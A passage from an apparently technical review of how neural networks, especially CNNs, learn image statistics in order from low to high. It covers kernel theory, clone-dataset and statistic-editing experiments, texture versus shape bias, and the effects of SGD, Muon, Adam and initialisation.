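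Xiao proves the general rule for deep networks whose inputs are large and whose filters don't overlap. An eigenvalue is of order d^(−I), where I is the sum of a frequency index and a spatial index. Frequency here means the degree of a polynomial, so a squared pixel counts twice. The spatial index measures the smallest set of connections that joins the relevant pixels to one another and to the output.

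Single pixels have an index of 1 in every architecture, so networks always learn first-order features first. After that, a CNN can learn a high-order pattern among neighbouring pixels before a low-order pattern among distant ones.

### What depth does to the ranking

The table gives the learning times this rule implies for five of the test functions in Xiao's experiments, with d = 256 and all constants set to 1. Each filter has 16 inputs in the two-layer CNN and 4 inputs in the four-layer CNN.

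| Pattern | Degree | Fully connected | Two-layer CNN | Four-layer CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | 1 | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| Two neighbouring pixels | 2 | 65,536 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Three pixels in two adjoining small patches | 3 | 16.8 million | 65,536 | 16,384 |
| Three pixels in one small patch, some squared | 5 | 1.1 trillion | 16.8 million | 65,536 |
| Two distant pixels | 2 | 65,536 | 65,536 | 65,536 |

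A four-layer CNN with smaller filters learns the local patterns faster than a two-layer CNN, but it learns the distant pair at the same speed. The four-layer CNN should learn the third-degree pattern before the distant pair. Added depth has almost no such effect in fully connected networks. Xiao compared ones with one and four hidden layers and found that the extra layers made little difference to what they learned.

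Xiao also trained networks of ordinary width with SGD on a sum of eight such functions. The index predicted the learning order reasonably well in the four-layer CNN, which learned the fifth-degree pattern completely, while the other two architectures made no progress on it. Contrary to the theory, SGD learned the distant pair later than the fifth-degree pattern, although the two have the same index, and even later than a fourth-degree pattern that should have been slower. Xiao suspects an effect of SGD that the kernel doesn't include.

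These inputs were artificial, with no correlations between patches. In photographs, nearby patches resemble one another, which changes both the eigenfunctions and the eigenvalues.

Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart (2022) prove a second theorem on locality in *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?* They fix the image size and increase the function's frequency, whereas Xiao fixes the degree of the pattern and lets the image grow. For deep ReLU networks, they find that the eigenvalue falls as k^(−1−D), where k is the frequency and D is the number of free dimensions in the smallest receptive field that contains all the relevant pixels.

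For example, an image might consist of eight two-pixel patches, each scaled to a fixed length so that a single angle describes it. A function of one patch has D = 1, and doubling its frequency divides its eigenvalue by 4. A function of all eight patches has D = 8, and doubling its frequency divides its eigenvalue by 512. In a fully connected network, the factor is 512 for both functions. A function of only two patches at opposite ends of the image also has D = 8, because only a receptive field covering the whole image contains both.

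In these theorems, two pixels count as far apart if the network combines them only in a late layer. When filters don't overlap, even adjacent pixels on either side of the image's midline may be combined only in the last layer. Cagnetta and colleagues found in simulations that their predictions still held when the filters overlapped.

Their main results concern the number of training examples rather than training time. Deep convolutional kernels need far fewer examples than fully connected ones when the target depends only on a small patch, or is a sum of functions that each depend on one. But if another very wide, deep CNN with random weights generates the labels, no method can reduce the error faster than n^(−3/D), where n is the number of examples and D now refers to the whole image. With D = 100, halving the error would take about ten billion times as many examples. An abstraction must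 therefore have more structure than "the output of a deep CNN" if a network is to learn it from a realistic amount of data.

### Shared weights and pooling

Weight sharing affects these rankings less than locality does. Xiao notes that, without pooling, a very wide CNN has the same kernel as a locally connected network, which has no weight sharing. A shared filter links the gradients at different positions, but each position has its own random output weights, so the terms that link two positions average to zero.

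Pooling, which averages a filter's outputs over several positions, makes weight sharing matter. According to Xiao's theorem, averaging over all positions leaves the eigenvalues of position-independent functions unchanged, so it doesn't speed up training when data are unlimited, but it reduces the number of examples needed by a factor equal to the number of positions averaged. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained on one eighth of the images reached 57.7 percent accuracy with its final pooling layer and 38.4 percent without it. With all the images, the accuracies were 76.5 and 74.5 percent.

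Bietti (2021), in *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models*, tested how much photographs depend on interactions between patches, using fixed convolutional kernels with three-by-three-pixel patches on CIFAR10. With a linear second layer, which only adds up functions of single patches, the kernel reached 80.9 percent accuracy. Allowing products of two patches raised this to 86.9 percent, and allowing interactions of every order raised it to 87.9 percent, so most of the gain came from pairs. Pooling in the first layer discourages functions that depend heavily on the exact distance between two patches, and pooling in the second discourages dependence on where the pair lies in the image. The experiments measured final accuracy, so they don't show when a network trained by SGD would learn each interaction.

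### Trained filters do not stay where they start

The main objection to the kernel account is that it treats K as fixed, while ordinary CNNs change their features during training. If K changes, so do the learning times. For example, a shared edge detector can speed up the learning of a later feature. A function with eigenvalue 0.1 takes 46 time units to learn. If learning it raises a second function's eigenvalue from 0.001 to 0.1, the second function's error reaches 1 percent after about 92 units instead of 4,605.

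Chowers and Weiss measured how strongly the first-layer filters of VGG11, a standard CNN, respond to each spatial frequency. After training on CIFAR10, this frequency profile had a correlation of about −0.13 with the profile at the random start, but 0.99 with the profiles of networks trained from other random starts. Training on random labels gave nearly the same profile, with a correlation of 0.90, so the filters' preferred frequencies come largely from the statistics of the image patches and not from the classes.

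*Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a rule for what the filters in every layer look like after training. The rule takes the gradient of the network's output with respect to each patch's pixels, multiplies this vector by its own transpose, and averages the result over patches and images. The resulting matrix shows which pixel combinations affect the output most. In AlexNet, VGG and ResNet models trained on ImageNet, the correlation between this matrix and the covariance of the learned filters was above 0.9 in most cases. Training had again moved the filters far from their random initial values. The paper proves the rule only for a single gradient step from zero weights, under further conditions on the later layers.

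They then gave a convolutional kernel the same ability with an algorithm that fits the kernel to the labels, computes the matrix, uses it to reweight the pixels in each patch, and fits the kernel again. The reweighted kernels picked out edges, and a multi-layer version classified images more accurately than fixed convolutional kernels did. This suggests that fixed kernels lack something that trained CNNs use.

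But filters do not always need to change during training. When Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer of deep VGG networks at its random values, performance hardly changed, because later layers compensated. The fixed kernel therefore describes the first steps of training most reliably, before the features have changed much. Its ranking of later, high-order patterns is less certain.

### Local filters can also come from the data

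A fully connected network can develop the small filters that a convolutional architecture imposes from the start. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained two-layer fully connected networks on artificial images. They sampled smooth Gaussian patterns and passed each pixel through a saturating function, which created sharp edges. The images belonged to two classes, which differed in how far apart pixels could be and still have similar values.

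About half of the hidden units developed large weights in only one small region. Together these regions covered the whole image, and the weights resembled the filters of a CNN trained on the same task. The remaining units developed wave-like weights across the image. The researchers repeated the experiment with Gaussian images that had the same covariances but no sharp edges. The network was only slightly less accurate, but none of its units became local.

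The local filters also took time to appear. At first, networks trained on the two kinds of images had the same test error, so only second-order statistics were affecting them. The errors diverged when the weights began to concentrate in small regions. In a simplified model with one neuron, Ingrosso and Goldt traced this concentration to the fourth-order cumulant. When they removed that term from the neuron's equation, its weights stayed spread out. So locality can be a result of learning higher-order statistics as well as a reason a CNN learns some of them early.

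## The order measured in trained image classifiers

Most theorems about learning order concern single neurons, linear networks or kernels. To test whether full CNNs learn photographs in the same order, researchers have compared CNNs with simpler classifiers, trained CNNs on imitation photographs, and edited the statistics of test images. The results suggest that CNNs rely on class means and covariances early in training, at least for small images. They provide much less evidence about the order in which CNNs learn higher-order statistics, or about whether CNNs learn texture before shape.

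### Early agreement with linear classifiers

In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues examined how much of a network's early success could be explained by a linear classifier, which detects only first-order features. One task was to separate the first five classes of CIFAR10 (planes, cars, birds, cats and deer) from the last five (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks).

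Two classifiers can have the same accuracy and be right about different images, so the researchers measured information instead. Let Y be the label, F the network's prediction and L the linear classifier's prediction. I(F; Y) is the information F gives about Y, and I(F; Y | L) is the information F still adds once L is known. The linear classifier then explains a share of the network's performance equal to

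[I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)] / I(F; Y).

This share was 80 percent when the network first did as well as the best linear classifier. It was only 31 percent for a comparison classifier that was just as accurate but gave correct answers on a random selection of images. The network and the linear classifier therefore agreed far more than their accuracy alone would produce. Several linear classifiers did about equally well, and the researchers picked the one that best fitted the network at that point in training, which probably raised the 80 percent figure somewhat.

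After the network had fitted every training image, it still did well on the images that the linear classifier got right.

Nakkiran and colleagues then compared an 18-layer network with small CNNs of two, four and six layers. Each small CNN explained most of the large network's performance until some point in training, which came later for deeper CNNs. The stages were less distinct than with the linear classifier. When the large network's performance matched that of the six-layer CNN, the CNN explained 72 percent of it, compared with 40 percent for a random classifier of equal accuracy.

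Because even a shallow CNN can represent high-order patterns, these experiments are good evidence that networks start with first-order statistics but do not show which statistics they learn next.

### Training on imitation photographs

Refinetti and colleagues trained the same network, ResNet18 (an 18-layer CNN with skip connections), on CIFAR10 and on three simplified imitations of it, which they call clones. They started every run from the same weights and tested every network on real CIFAR10 photographs. As with the Gaussian imitations of the two rectangles, training on a clone should work as well as training on photographs for as long as the network uses only statistics that the clone preserves.

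The first clone was a Gaussian mixture, with images drawn from one Gaussian distribution per class. It kept each class's mean and covariance but no higher cumulants. For the second, the researchers trained ten image generators, one per class. They used Wasserstein GANs (WGANs), whose images came close to the correct means and covariances, because ordinary generators produced attractive images with the wrong covariances. The third clone, cifar5m, consisted of more realistic images from a diffusion model, labeled by a separate classifier.

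| Clone | What it keeps of each class | Steps with matching accuracy | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | Mean and covariance | About 50 | 0.13 |
| WGAN | Mean, covariance and some higher-order structure | About 1,000 | 2.6 |
| cifar5m | More of the higher-order structure | About 2,000 | 5.1 |

A full run took 200 passes, or about 78,000 steps, so even the longest match covered less than 3 percent of it. The later gap was moderate for cifar5m. When the dataset's creators tested it earlier, a ResNet18 trained on cifar5m reached 89 percent accuracy on real photographs, compared with 95 percent for one trained on CIFAR10. The moderate gap may be why Refinetti and colleagues also describe the two runs as agreeing for almost the entire training.

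The same sequence appeared in LeNet (a small, early CNN), DenseNet121 (a much deeper one), a fully connected two-layer network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches without convolutions. The sequence therefore does not require a convolutional architecture. The fully connected network eventually did better on photographs after training on the Gaussian mixture than after training on the WGAN images, apparently because accurate means and covariances mattered more for it than approximate higher-order statistics. LeNet did better after training on the WGAN images.

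The Gaussian clone was only an approximate second-order copy. The researchers sampled the three colour channels separately, which appears to leave out the covariance between, for example, a pixel's red and blue values. They also clipped values outside 0 to 255, which slightly changes the means and covariances. A more faithful copy might have matched for longer than 50 steps.

The early mismatch may also arise because one Gaussian per class is too crude, since a class can contain several distinct groups of images. Refinetti and colleagues tested this by merging the ten classes into two and building one clone with two Gaussians and another with ten. LeNets trained on either clone matched the network trained on photographs for the same number of steps. The extra Gaussians helped only later, which suggests that higher-order cumulants caused the mismatch.

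The results for CIFAR100, which has 100 classes, were less clear. The fully connected network and LeNet again matched their Gaussian clones at first, but the deeper networks diverged from theirs very early. Deeper networks may have started using higher-order statistics sooner. The clone may also have been less accurate, because CIFAR100 has only 500 training images per class. A covariance matrix taken directly from 500 images can capture variation in at most 499 directions, while a single colour channel has 1,024 pixels.

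Accuracy is also a coarse way to compare networks. If two networks each classify about 40 percent of the images correctly and their errors are independent, both will be right on only about 16 percent. If a network trained on Gaussian noise is as accurate as one trained on photographs, means and covariances are enough to reach that accuracy, but the network trained on photographs may also have used other statistics.

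### Giving one class the statistics of another

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* reverses the design by training networks on real images and changing the statistics of the test images. The networks were ConvNeXt V2 and RegNet-Y, two modern CNN families, and Swin Transformer V2. If a network relies on low-order statistics, it should classify a photograph of a plane as "cat" when the photograph has been given the low-order statistics of the cat class.

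The first-order edit treats each pixel separately. It ranks the pixel's value among the values at that position in the original class, then replaces it with the value of the same rank in the target class. When a photograph of a dog is edited towards the goldfish class, the grass gets slightly darker and the dog's coat turns reddish, but a person still sees a dog.

The second-order edit changes the means and covariances together. If the original class has mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁, and the target class has μ₂ and Σ₂, the edited image is

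x′ = A(x − μ₁) + μ₂, where A Σ₁ A = Σ₂

and A is symmetric with positive eigenvalues. Of all edits that produce the target mean and covariance, this one changes the images least, as measured by the average squared distance. For a single pixel, A is just the ratio of the standard deviations. Suppose the pixel averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the original class, and 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the target class. A value of 0.4 is one standard deviation above the first mean, so it becomes 0.8, one standard deviation above the second.

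The researchers then counted how often a network chose the target class. Random guessing would score 10 percent, and a good classifier that ignored the edit would score far lower because it would choose the original class. On CIFAR10, every type of network scored well above 10 percent early in training. For the first-order edit, the score peaked after 512 steps. For the second-order edit, ConvNeXt's score peaked at over 40 percent after 1,024 steps. By the end of training, scores had often fallen below 10 percent, so the networks were classifying edited images by features the edits had not changed.

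This peak is compatible with the much shorter 50-step match in the clone experiment. That match ends as soon as training on photographs brings any extra benefit, whereas an edit can work for as long as low-order statistics strongly influence the answer. The training schedules also differed. ConvNeXt's learning rate rose gradually over the first 2,000 steps. If the rise was linear, the first 1,024 steps were equivalent to only about 262 at the full rate.

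### Removing the higher orders

In a second test, the researchers generated images that had the low-order statistics of a class and were otherwise as random as possible. For the first-order images, they drew each pixel independently from the values at that position in the class's images, which produces tinted noise. For the second-order images, they used a Gaussian with the class's mean and covariance. A network that uses only low-order statistics should classify these images as well as it classifies photographs.

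Accuracy peaked earlier on the first-order images than on the second-order images, and at a lower level. Early in training, some networks classified the first-order images, which look like static, more accurately than real photographs. This is probably because the pixels in static vary independently, so the variation averages out over thousands of pixels and leaves the class mean easy to detect. In a photograph, pixels vary together, for instance when the whole scene is dark, so the variation doesn't average out.

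Later in training, accuracy on the artificial images fell, but only a little for handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. In those datasets, images with the right means and covariances already look realistic, so a network that has learned higher-order statistics can still recognise them.

For photographs of house numbers, however, no network ever did better than chance on the first-order images. The researchers suggest that the digits vary so much in colour, font and background that first-order features hardly distinguish them. Networks therefore go through a useful first-order stage only if the classes differ in their first-order statistics.

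The later fall in accuracy does not prove that training erases what the network learned first. Nakkiran and colleagues found that networks continued to do well on the images that a linear classifier got right. A trained network may use average colour only in combination with edges, so that it fails on static, which has no meaningful edges, but still classifies those photographs correctly. It may also have found new features for those photographs.

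The researchers trained ConvNeXt V2 in five sizes and Swin Transformers of roughly similar sizes, and the curves were much alike across sizes. This comparison does not isolate depth, because larger models can also be wider, but it gives no sign that larger networks skip the low-order stage or stay in it much longer.

### Third-order statistics and larger images

Neither design can establish a complete sequence of third, fourth and higher orders. A distribution with no nonzero cumulants beyond the mean always produces the same image, and one with a covariance but no higher cumulants is Gaussian. Any other distribution has infinitely many nonzero cumulants, so nobody can build a clone with the first three cumulants of a class and none beyond them. The WGAN and cifar5m images contain many orders at once, so the matches of 1,000 and 2,000 steps don't mark the ends of a third-order and a fourth-order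 stage.

Refinetti and colleagues note that the WGAN and cifar5m images probably do not have exactly the same third- and fourth-order cumulants as CIFAR10. If the networks used these cumulants in full, the accuracy of the runs on these two clones should have diverged from that of the real run soon after the Gaussian run did, but it stayed close for much longer. The researchers suspect that only part of each higher-order cumulant matters at that stage.

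The experiments also used small images, because the number of statistics grows quickly with image size. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so its covariance matrix has 151 million entries and its table of third-order statistics has 1.9 trillion. That table would fill nearly eight terabytes, so the researchers had to process it in slices. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet photographs, the covariance matrix alone would have about 23 billion entries per class.

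Image size may affect the result. The researchers built a dataset of 200,000 photographs, each 64 by 64 pixels, with ten classes that roughly match those of CIFAR10. The peaks on second-order images were somewhat lower than those for CIFAR10, whose images are 32 by 32. The researchers suggest that networks may start using higher-order statistics sooner when images have more pixels. If this trend continues at larger sizes, the low-order stage would be less pronounced in an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

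Ricci and colleagues give another reason to expect networks to use higher orders early when they learn from photographs. Photographs have an uneven spectrum, in which coarse waves dominate. In their simulations, which included deep CNNs trained on ImageNet and CIFAR100, this unevenness made networks learn phase information faster, even when the spectrum itself did not help to separate the classes. In their simplified model with N input values, SGD needs more than about N³ examples to learn the phases if all waves are equally strong, but the number can be almost proportional to N if the spectrum is uneven like that of photographs.

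The tests also do not show why networks learn low-order statistics first. Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks might simply favour patterns that are disproportionately common in the training data, and that in nature these tend to be describable by low-order statistics. The clone and editing experiments do not rule this out, because they change the statistics of natural images without making higher-order patterns more frequent than low-order ones.

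### The order of a texture

Much of the other evidence on what CNNs learn concerns texture and shape, but texture is not always a low-order pattern, and shape is not always an abstraction.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same at every position. By this definition, a picture filled with bottles is a texture, but a single bottle is not. Because a texture's mean is the same everywhere, its only first-order property is its average colour. Its covariances determine only its power spectrum, which is the strength of each wave that makes up the image, so two textures can have the same average colour and power spectrum and still look different.

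For example, two black-and-white textures can be built from pixels with values of +1 and −1. In both, the top row and left column are coin flips. The remaining pixels are chosen so that the product of the four pixels in every two-by-two block is +1 in the first texture and −1 in the second. In both textures, each pixel is bright half of the time and any two or three pixels are independent of one another, so the means, covariances and third-order statistics are identical. The textures differ only when four pixels are considered together, so the difference has order four even though it fits within a two-by-two filter.

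Real textures often combine patterns of several orders, so learning to recognise them can have both an early and a late stage, as it did for the cotton and lace patches used by Ricci and colleagues.

Shape can also be low-order. Handwritten digits are roughly centred and similar in size, so the average image of a class shows the digit's outline. This is why artificial digits that match real ones only in their means and covariances are still recognisable. Cats are photographed in many poses and positions, so their outline barely shows in the average image, and recognising it takes higher-order features. If a network relies more on texture than on shape, this may reflect a bias towards small patterns rather than towards low statistical order.

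### Texture and shape in ImageNet classifiers

The best-known evidence for this kind of preference comes from Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict test. They made 1,280 images from 16 categories, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and showed them to people and to CNNs trained on ImageNet. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that matched the shape, out of those that matched either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9 percent for people, 42.9 percent for AlexNet, and 22.1 percent for ResNet-50.

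Networks can do well on ImageNet without learning whole shapes. A modified ResNet-50 that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels included the correct class among its five best guesses for 70.0 percent of the photographs, compared with 92.9 percent for the ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. On these images the patch-based network reached only 10.0 percent. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0 percent, and its shape bias rose to 81 percent. The architecture can therefore learn to rely on shape when texture is uninformative.

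Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether shape or texture is easier to learn. They trained networks on images with both a shape label and a texture label, using one kind of label at a time. In the fairest comparison, each image was a large letter made of small copies of another letter, so shape and texture differed only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 both learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it with less training and fewer examples. These images are far from natural ones, but the results contradict the idea that CNNs always learn small patterns more easily.

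How researchers prepared the training images had a large effect on shape bias. Standard ImageNet training uses random crops, some of which cover only 8 percent of the picture and remove most of the object's outline. Switching to central crops raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5 to 28.4 percent. Larger random crops, strong colour changes, blur, noise and longer training together raised it to 62.2 percent, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6 to 71.1 percent.

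Hermann and colleagues also found that networks had more information about shape than their answers reflected. They trained simple classifiers to identify the shape or the texture from the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. On images whose shape and texture conflicted, these classifiers identified the shape 77.9 percent of the time and the texture 65.6 percent. AlexNet's final layers discarded part of the shape information, so a network that answers by texture may still have learned the shape.

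Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the cue-conflict result itself. They argue that the images carried over colour and pieces of outline along with the texture, and that the texture covered the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

They instead suppressed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To suppress texture, they smoothed away fine detail. To suppress shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling nine large pieces disturbs the overall shape, while shuffling 36 smaller ones also breaks up the parts of the object.

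| Observer | Texture suppressed | Nine pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 93% | 95% | 65% |

The figures are the share of the original accuracy that remained. Burgert and colleagues conclude that older CNNs depend mainly on local shape rather than texture. In an image 224 pixels wide, each of the 36 pieces is about 37 pixels across, and shuffling preserves the texture within it. A network that relied only on small texture patches should therefore have kept much more of its accuracy than the standard ResNet-50 did. The ResNet-50 evidently needs structures larger than one piece, such as parts of objects, although it depends less on how those parts fit together.

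The comparison still understates the role of texture. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while shuffling into 36 pieces left less than a fifth of the shape information. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which may confuse a network. The 80 and 28 percent figures therefore come from interventions of unequal strength. The cue-conflict test measures which cue a network follows when two cues disagree, whereas the suppression test measures how well it performs when one cue is suppressed.

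The balance also depends on the subject matter. Burgert and colleagues found that the same architecture relied more on texture when trained on satellite and aerial photographs, and more on colour when trained on medical images.

### Texture and shape during training

Few of these experiments tested the networks during training. In one that did, Hermann and colleagues trained Inception-ResNet v2, a deep CNN, on ImageNet and repeatedly tested it on the cue-conflict images. The share of images it classified by texture peaked very early and then declined. The network gave more shape-based answers at every stage when trained on central crops than when trained on random crops.

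Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tracked ResNet-50 in the same way. With ordinary training, the network preferred texture throughout, with an average shape bias of about 43 percent. They trained a second network on images that imitated the development of human sight from birth to age 25. The images began blurred, with weak colours and low contrast, and gradually became normal. Each pass through the data represented two months of life. This network had a strong shape bias after about ten passes, or 20 months, and kept it.

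Training on coarse patterns does not by itself produce a strong shape bias. When Lu and colleagues tested the changes separately, blur, which removes high spatial frequencies, raised the final shape bias only from 34 to 41 percent, whereas networks trained with the gradual change in contrast reached 73 percent. When they presented the same levels of blur, contrast and colour in a random order, the shape bias was markedly lower from the 20-month point onwards.

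These measurements suggest that texture dominates early decisions in ordinary ImageNet training and that training on different images can reverse this. They don't show the order of the statistics behind those decisions. Measuring once per pass can also miss the earliest stage of training, since a pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes 5,000 steps with batches of 256. In the CIFAR10 editing experiments, ConvNeXt's sensitivity to second-order statistics had already peaked by step 1,024.

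## Whether gradient descent, the random start or the data sets the order

One way to look for the cause of networks learning low-order patterns first is to change one ingredient of training and see whether they still do. Few such experiments have tracked the order of learning. Most compare finished networks, which is weaker evidence because two networks can end up using the same features after learning them in different orders.

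### Starting from a trained network

Random weights might favour low-order statistics by themselves. A unit with many independent random weights adds up many small contributions. By the central limit theorem, this sum tends to be nearly Gaussian across images, even if the individual pixels are not. A mean and a covariance describe a Gaussian completely, so later layers would at first receive little information beyond these two statistics.

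Refinetti and colleagues tested this by starting from a ResNet18 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, whose weights were large and strongly correlated. They retrained all its layers on CIFAR10 and on the clones, as they had done from a random start. The network learned considerably faster and reached a higher final accuracy, but it still used low-order statistics first.

So the sequence does not require small, independent starting weights. The result is also evidence against the difficulty of finding useful filters as the only explanation, because ImageNet training had already produced filters for edges and more complex shapes. The output layer probably still started from random weights, since a network with 1,000 ImageNet outputs needs a new one for ten classes. Gradient descent may have first learned the strongest correlations between the existing features and the new labels.

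### How long the initial scale matters

The scale of the random start can also matter. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer residual CNN on CIFAR10 from 25 initial scales between 0.1 and 2.5. With SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128, test accuracy fell from 85.0 percent at the smallest scale to 58.6 percent at the largest, although every network fitted at least 99.5 percent of its training images. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 hardly changed this gap. With Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, the gap was only 4.3 points. A standard SGD recipe, with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay (which shrinks all weights a little at each step) and altered copies of the images, removed the gap and reached 94.2 percent test accuracy.

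Batch normalisation may explain part of the gap. It cancels the scale of the filters before it, so multiplying their weights by c leaves the outputs unchanged but divides the gradient by c. Relative to the size of the weights, each SGD step is then 1/c² as large. The relative step is 625 times smaller at a scale of 2.5 than at 0.1. At the largest scale, the network may have fitted the labels with filters that had barely changed.

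Das and colleagues use a network that outputs abx, where a and b are weights, to illustrate how training erases its random start. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps never changes the imbalance between the weights, a² − b². A step of size η multiplies this imbalance by 1 − η²g², where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to ab. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks it faster, at a rate proportional to ηλ. In the CNNs, the sum of ηλ over all steps predicted well how much of the start the network forgot. The gap was 17.4 points when this sum was 0.94 and less than one point when it was 4.7.

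These experiments measured final accuracy, not the order of learning, which could depend differently on the random start. In Refinetti and colleagues' runs, the learning rate was 0.005 and the weight decay 0.0005, so their product summed over the first 1,000 steps is only 0.0025, or about 0.025 if momentum makes each step ten times as effective. By then the network already used statistics beyond the mean and covariance. The initial scale could therefore have shaped the order of early learning even if its effect was gone by the end of training.

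### An optimiser that learns components in parallel

The gradient for a layer is a matrix that can be split into components. Each component links one direction in the layer's inputs to one direction in its outputs and has a strength, called a singular value. Gradient descent moves the weights along each component in proportion to its strength. Muon, an optimiser popular for language models because it trains them quickly, sets all these strengths to about 1. Spectral descent is a simplified version that sets them to exactly 1 and leaves out momentum.

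The earlier example was a linear network with a separate pair of weights for each of two features, whose correlations with the label are 1 and 0.5. Gradient descent learned the stronger feature first. Under spectral descent, both pairs grow at the same speed, but the weaker feature's weights only have to reach √0.5, or 0.71, so the network finishes learning it first. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes this contrast for two-layer linear networks. Gradient descent has to escape a saddle point for each component, while spectral descent avoids the saddles.

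They then compared SGD with Muon in a CNN. Each training image showed a handwritten digit and one extra lit pixel, whose position also indicated the class. The SGD network relied on the digit alone for longer than the Muon network did before starting to use the pixel. After training, on test images where the digit and pixel indicated different classes, the SGD network more often chose the digit's class, and the Muon network the pixel's.

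The extra pixel is a first-order feature, so SGD did not simply learn the lowest-order feature first. The pixel was also faint compared with the digit. In a model that computes a weighted sum, a pixel's brightness scales both the gradient on its weight and that weight's effect on the output, so learning speed grows with the square of the brightness. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, Muon instead did better than SGD on digits without the pixel.

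Learning in parallel can also prevent a network from finding structure that several tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network on one task with seven input formats and seven output formats, using 14 of the 49 possible pairings. When trained with SGD, the network also solved the pairings it had never seen, but when trained with spectral descent, it mostly failed on them. They found a similar result with a small transformer that learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, the transformer could also count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, but when trained with Muon, it could not.

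### Noise can restore the sequence

In *From Parallel to Sequential*, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) showed that small batches can bring back sequential learning under Muon. For one component, spectral descent uses only the sign of the remaining error. Random noise flips this sign more often when the error is small. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 5, the average sign is 0.16 for an error of 1 and 0.08 for an error of 0.5. The average update is therefore roughly proportional to the error, as in gradient descent.

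However, the restored sequence is much less pronounced in a two-layer network. The table applies their equations to two components with strengths 1 and 0.5 and initial weights of 0.001.

| Method | Progress of the weaker component when the stronger reaches 90% |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.6% |
| Spectral descent with strong noise | 74% |
| Spectral descent without noise | 100% |

Extra layers widen the gaps between when components are learned. In the limit of infinitely many layers, noisy spectral descent follows the same equation as gradient descent with two layers. The derivation assumes equal noise in all directions, which real batches do not produce. In simulations of matrix factorisation with small batches, the components appeared in a clearer sequence than the two-layer equation predicts.

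Jacobs and Burkholz measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions a weight matrix uses, in larger networks. Smaller batches gave lower ranks in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. In a language model with 162 million weights, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6 percent. Neither measurement shows which features the networks learned first. Dragutinović and colleagues also trained their CNN on random batches, and with Muon it still learned the pixel early, so ordinary batch noise is not always enough to restore the sequence.

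### Adam and the choice between features

Adam also weakens the preference for simple features. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, prove this for a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights, unlimited data and a linear loss. One class forms a single Gaussian cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters, at the upper right and lower right. Gradient descent turns every unit towards the horizontal axis, and the network learns a straight boundary. A simplified Adam, which moves each weight by the same amount using only the sign of its gradient, turns some units towards the diagonals. The boundary then bends around the left-hand cluster and comes closer to the best possible boundary.

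In one experiment, researchers stacked a picture of a handwritten digit on top of a CIFAR10 picture of a car or truck. The digit predicted the label 95 percent of the time, and the vehicle always did. They then measured accuracy on the hardest group of test images, in which the digit and the vehicle could indicate different labels. A ResNet-based model scored 0.8 percent after training with SGD and 14.2 percent with Adam. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised the scores to 71.0 percent for SGD and 84.7 percent for Adam. The SGD network had therefore learned much about vehicles, but its last layer used little of that information.

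This seems to conflict with the faint-pixel experiment, in which SGD relied less on the misleading feature than Adam or Muon did. The strength of that feature may explain the difference, because SGD concentrates on a misleading feature when it is strong but leaves it until later when it is faint. Vasudeva and colleagues mainly compared finished networks, so their results do not show whether Adam changes the order in which a CNN learns image statistics. Bardone, Merger and Goldt trained their U-Net with an optimiser other than plain SGD, and it still used means and covariances first.

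### Simple functions without training

An architecture can favour simple functions before any training. According to Refinetti and colleagues, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis showed that most networks with random weights compute functions with short descriptions, at least when inputs and outputs are binary. That work did not cover how networks learn.

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, plotted the functions computed by fully connected networks with two inputs and random weights. They measured how fast each function varied, the degree of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well its outputs compressed. ReLU networks produced simple functions at every depth and weight size the researchers tried. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. ReLU differs because ReLU(cs) = c · ReLU(s) for positive c, so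 larger weights mostly rescale the output. With tanh, larger weights turn a gentle slope into a sharp step.

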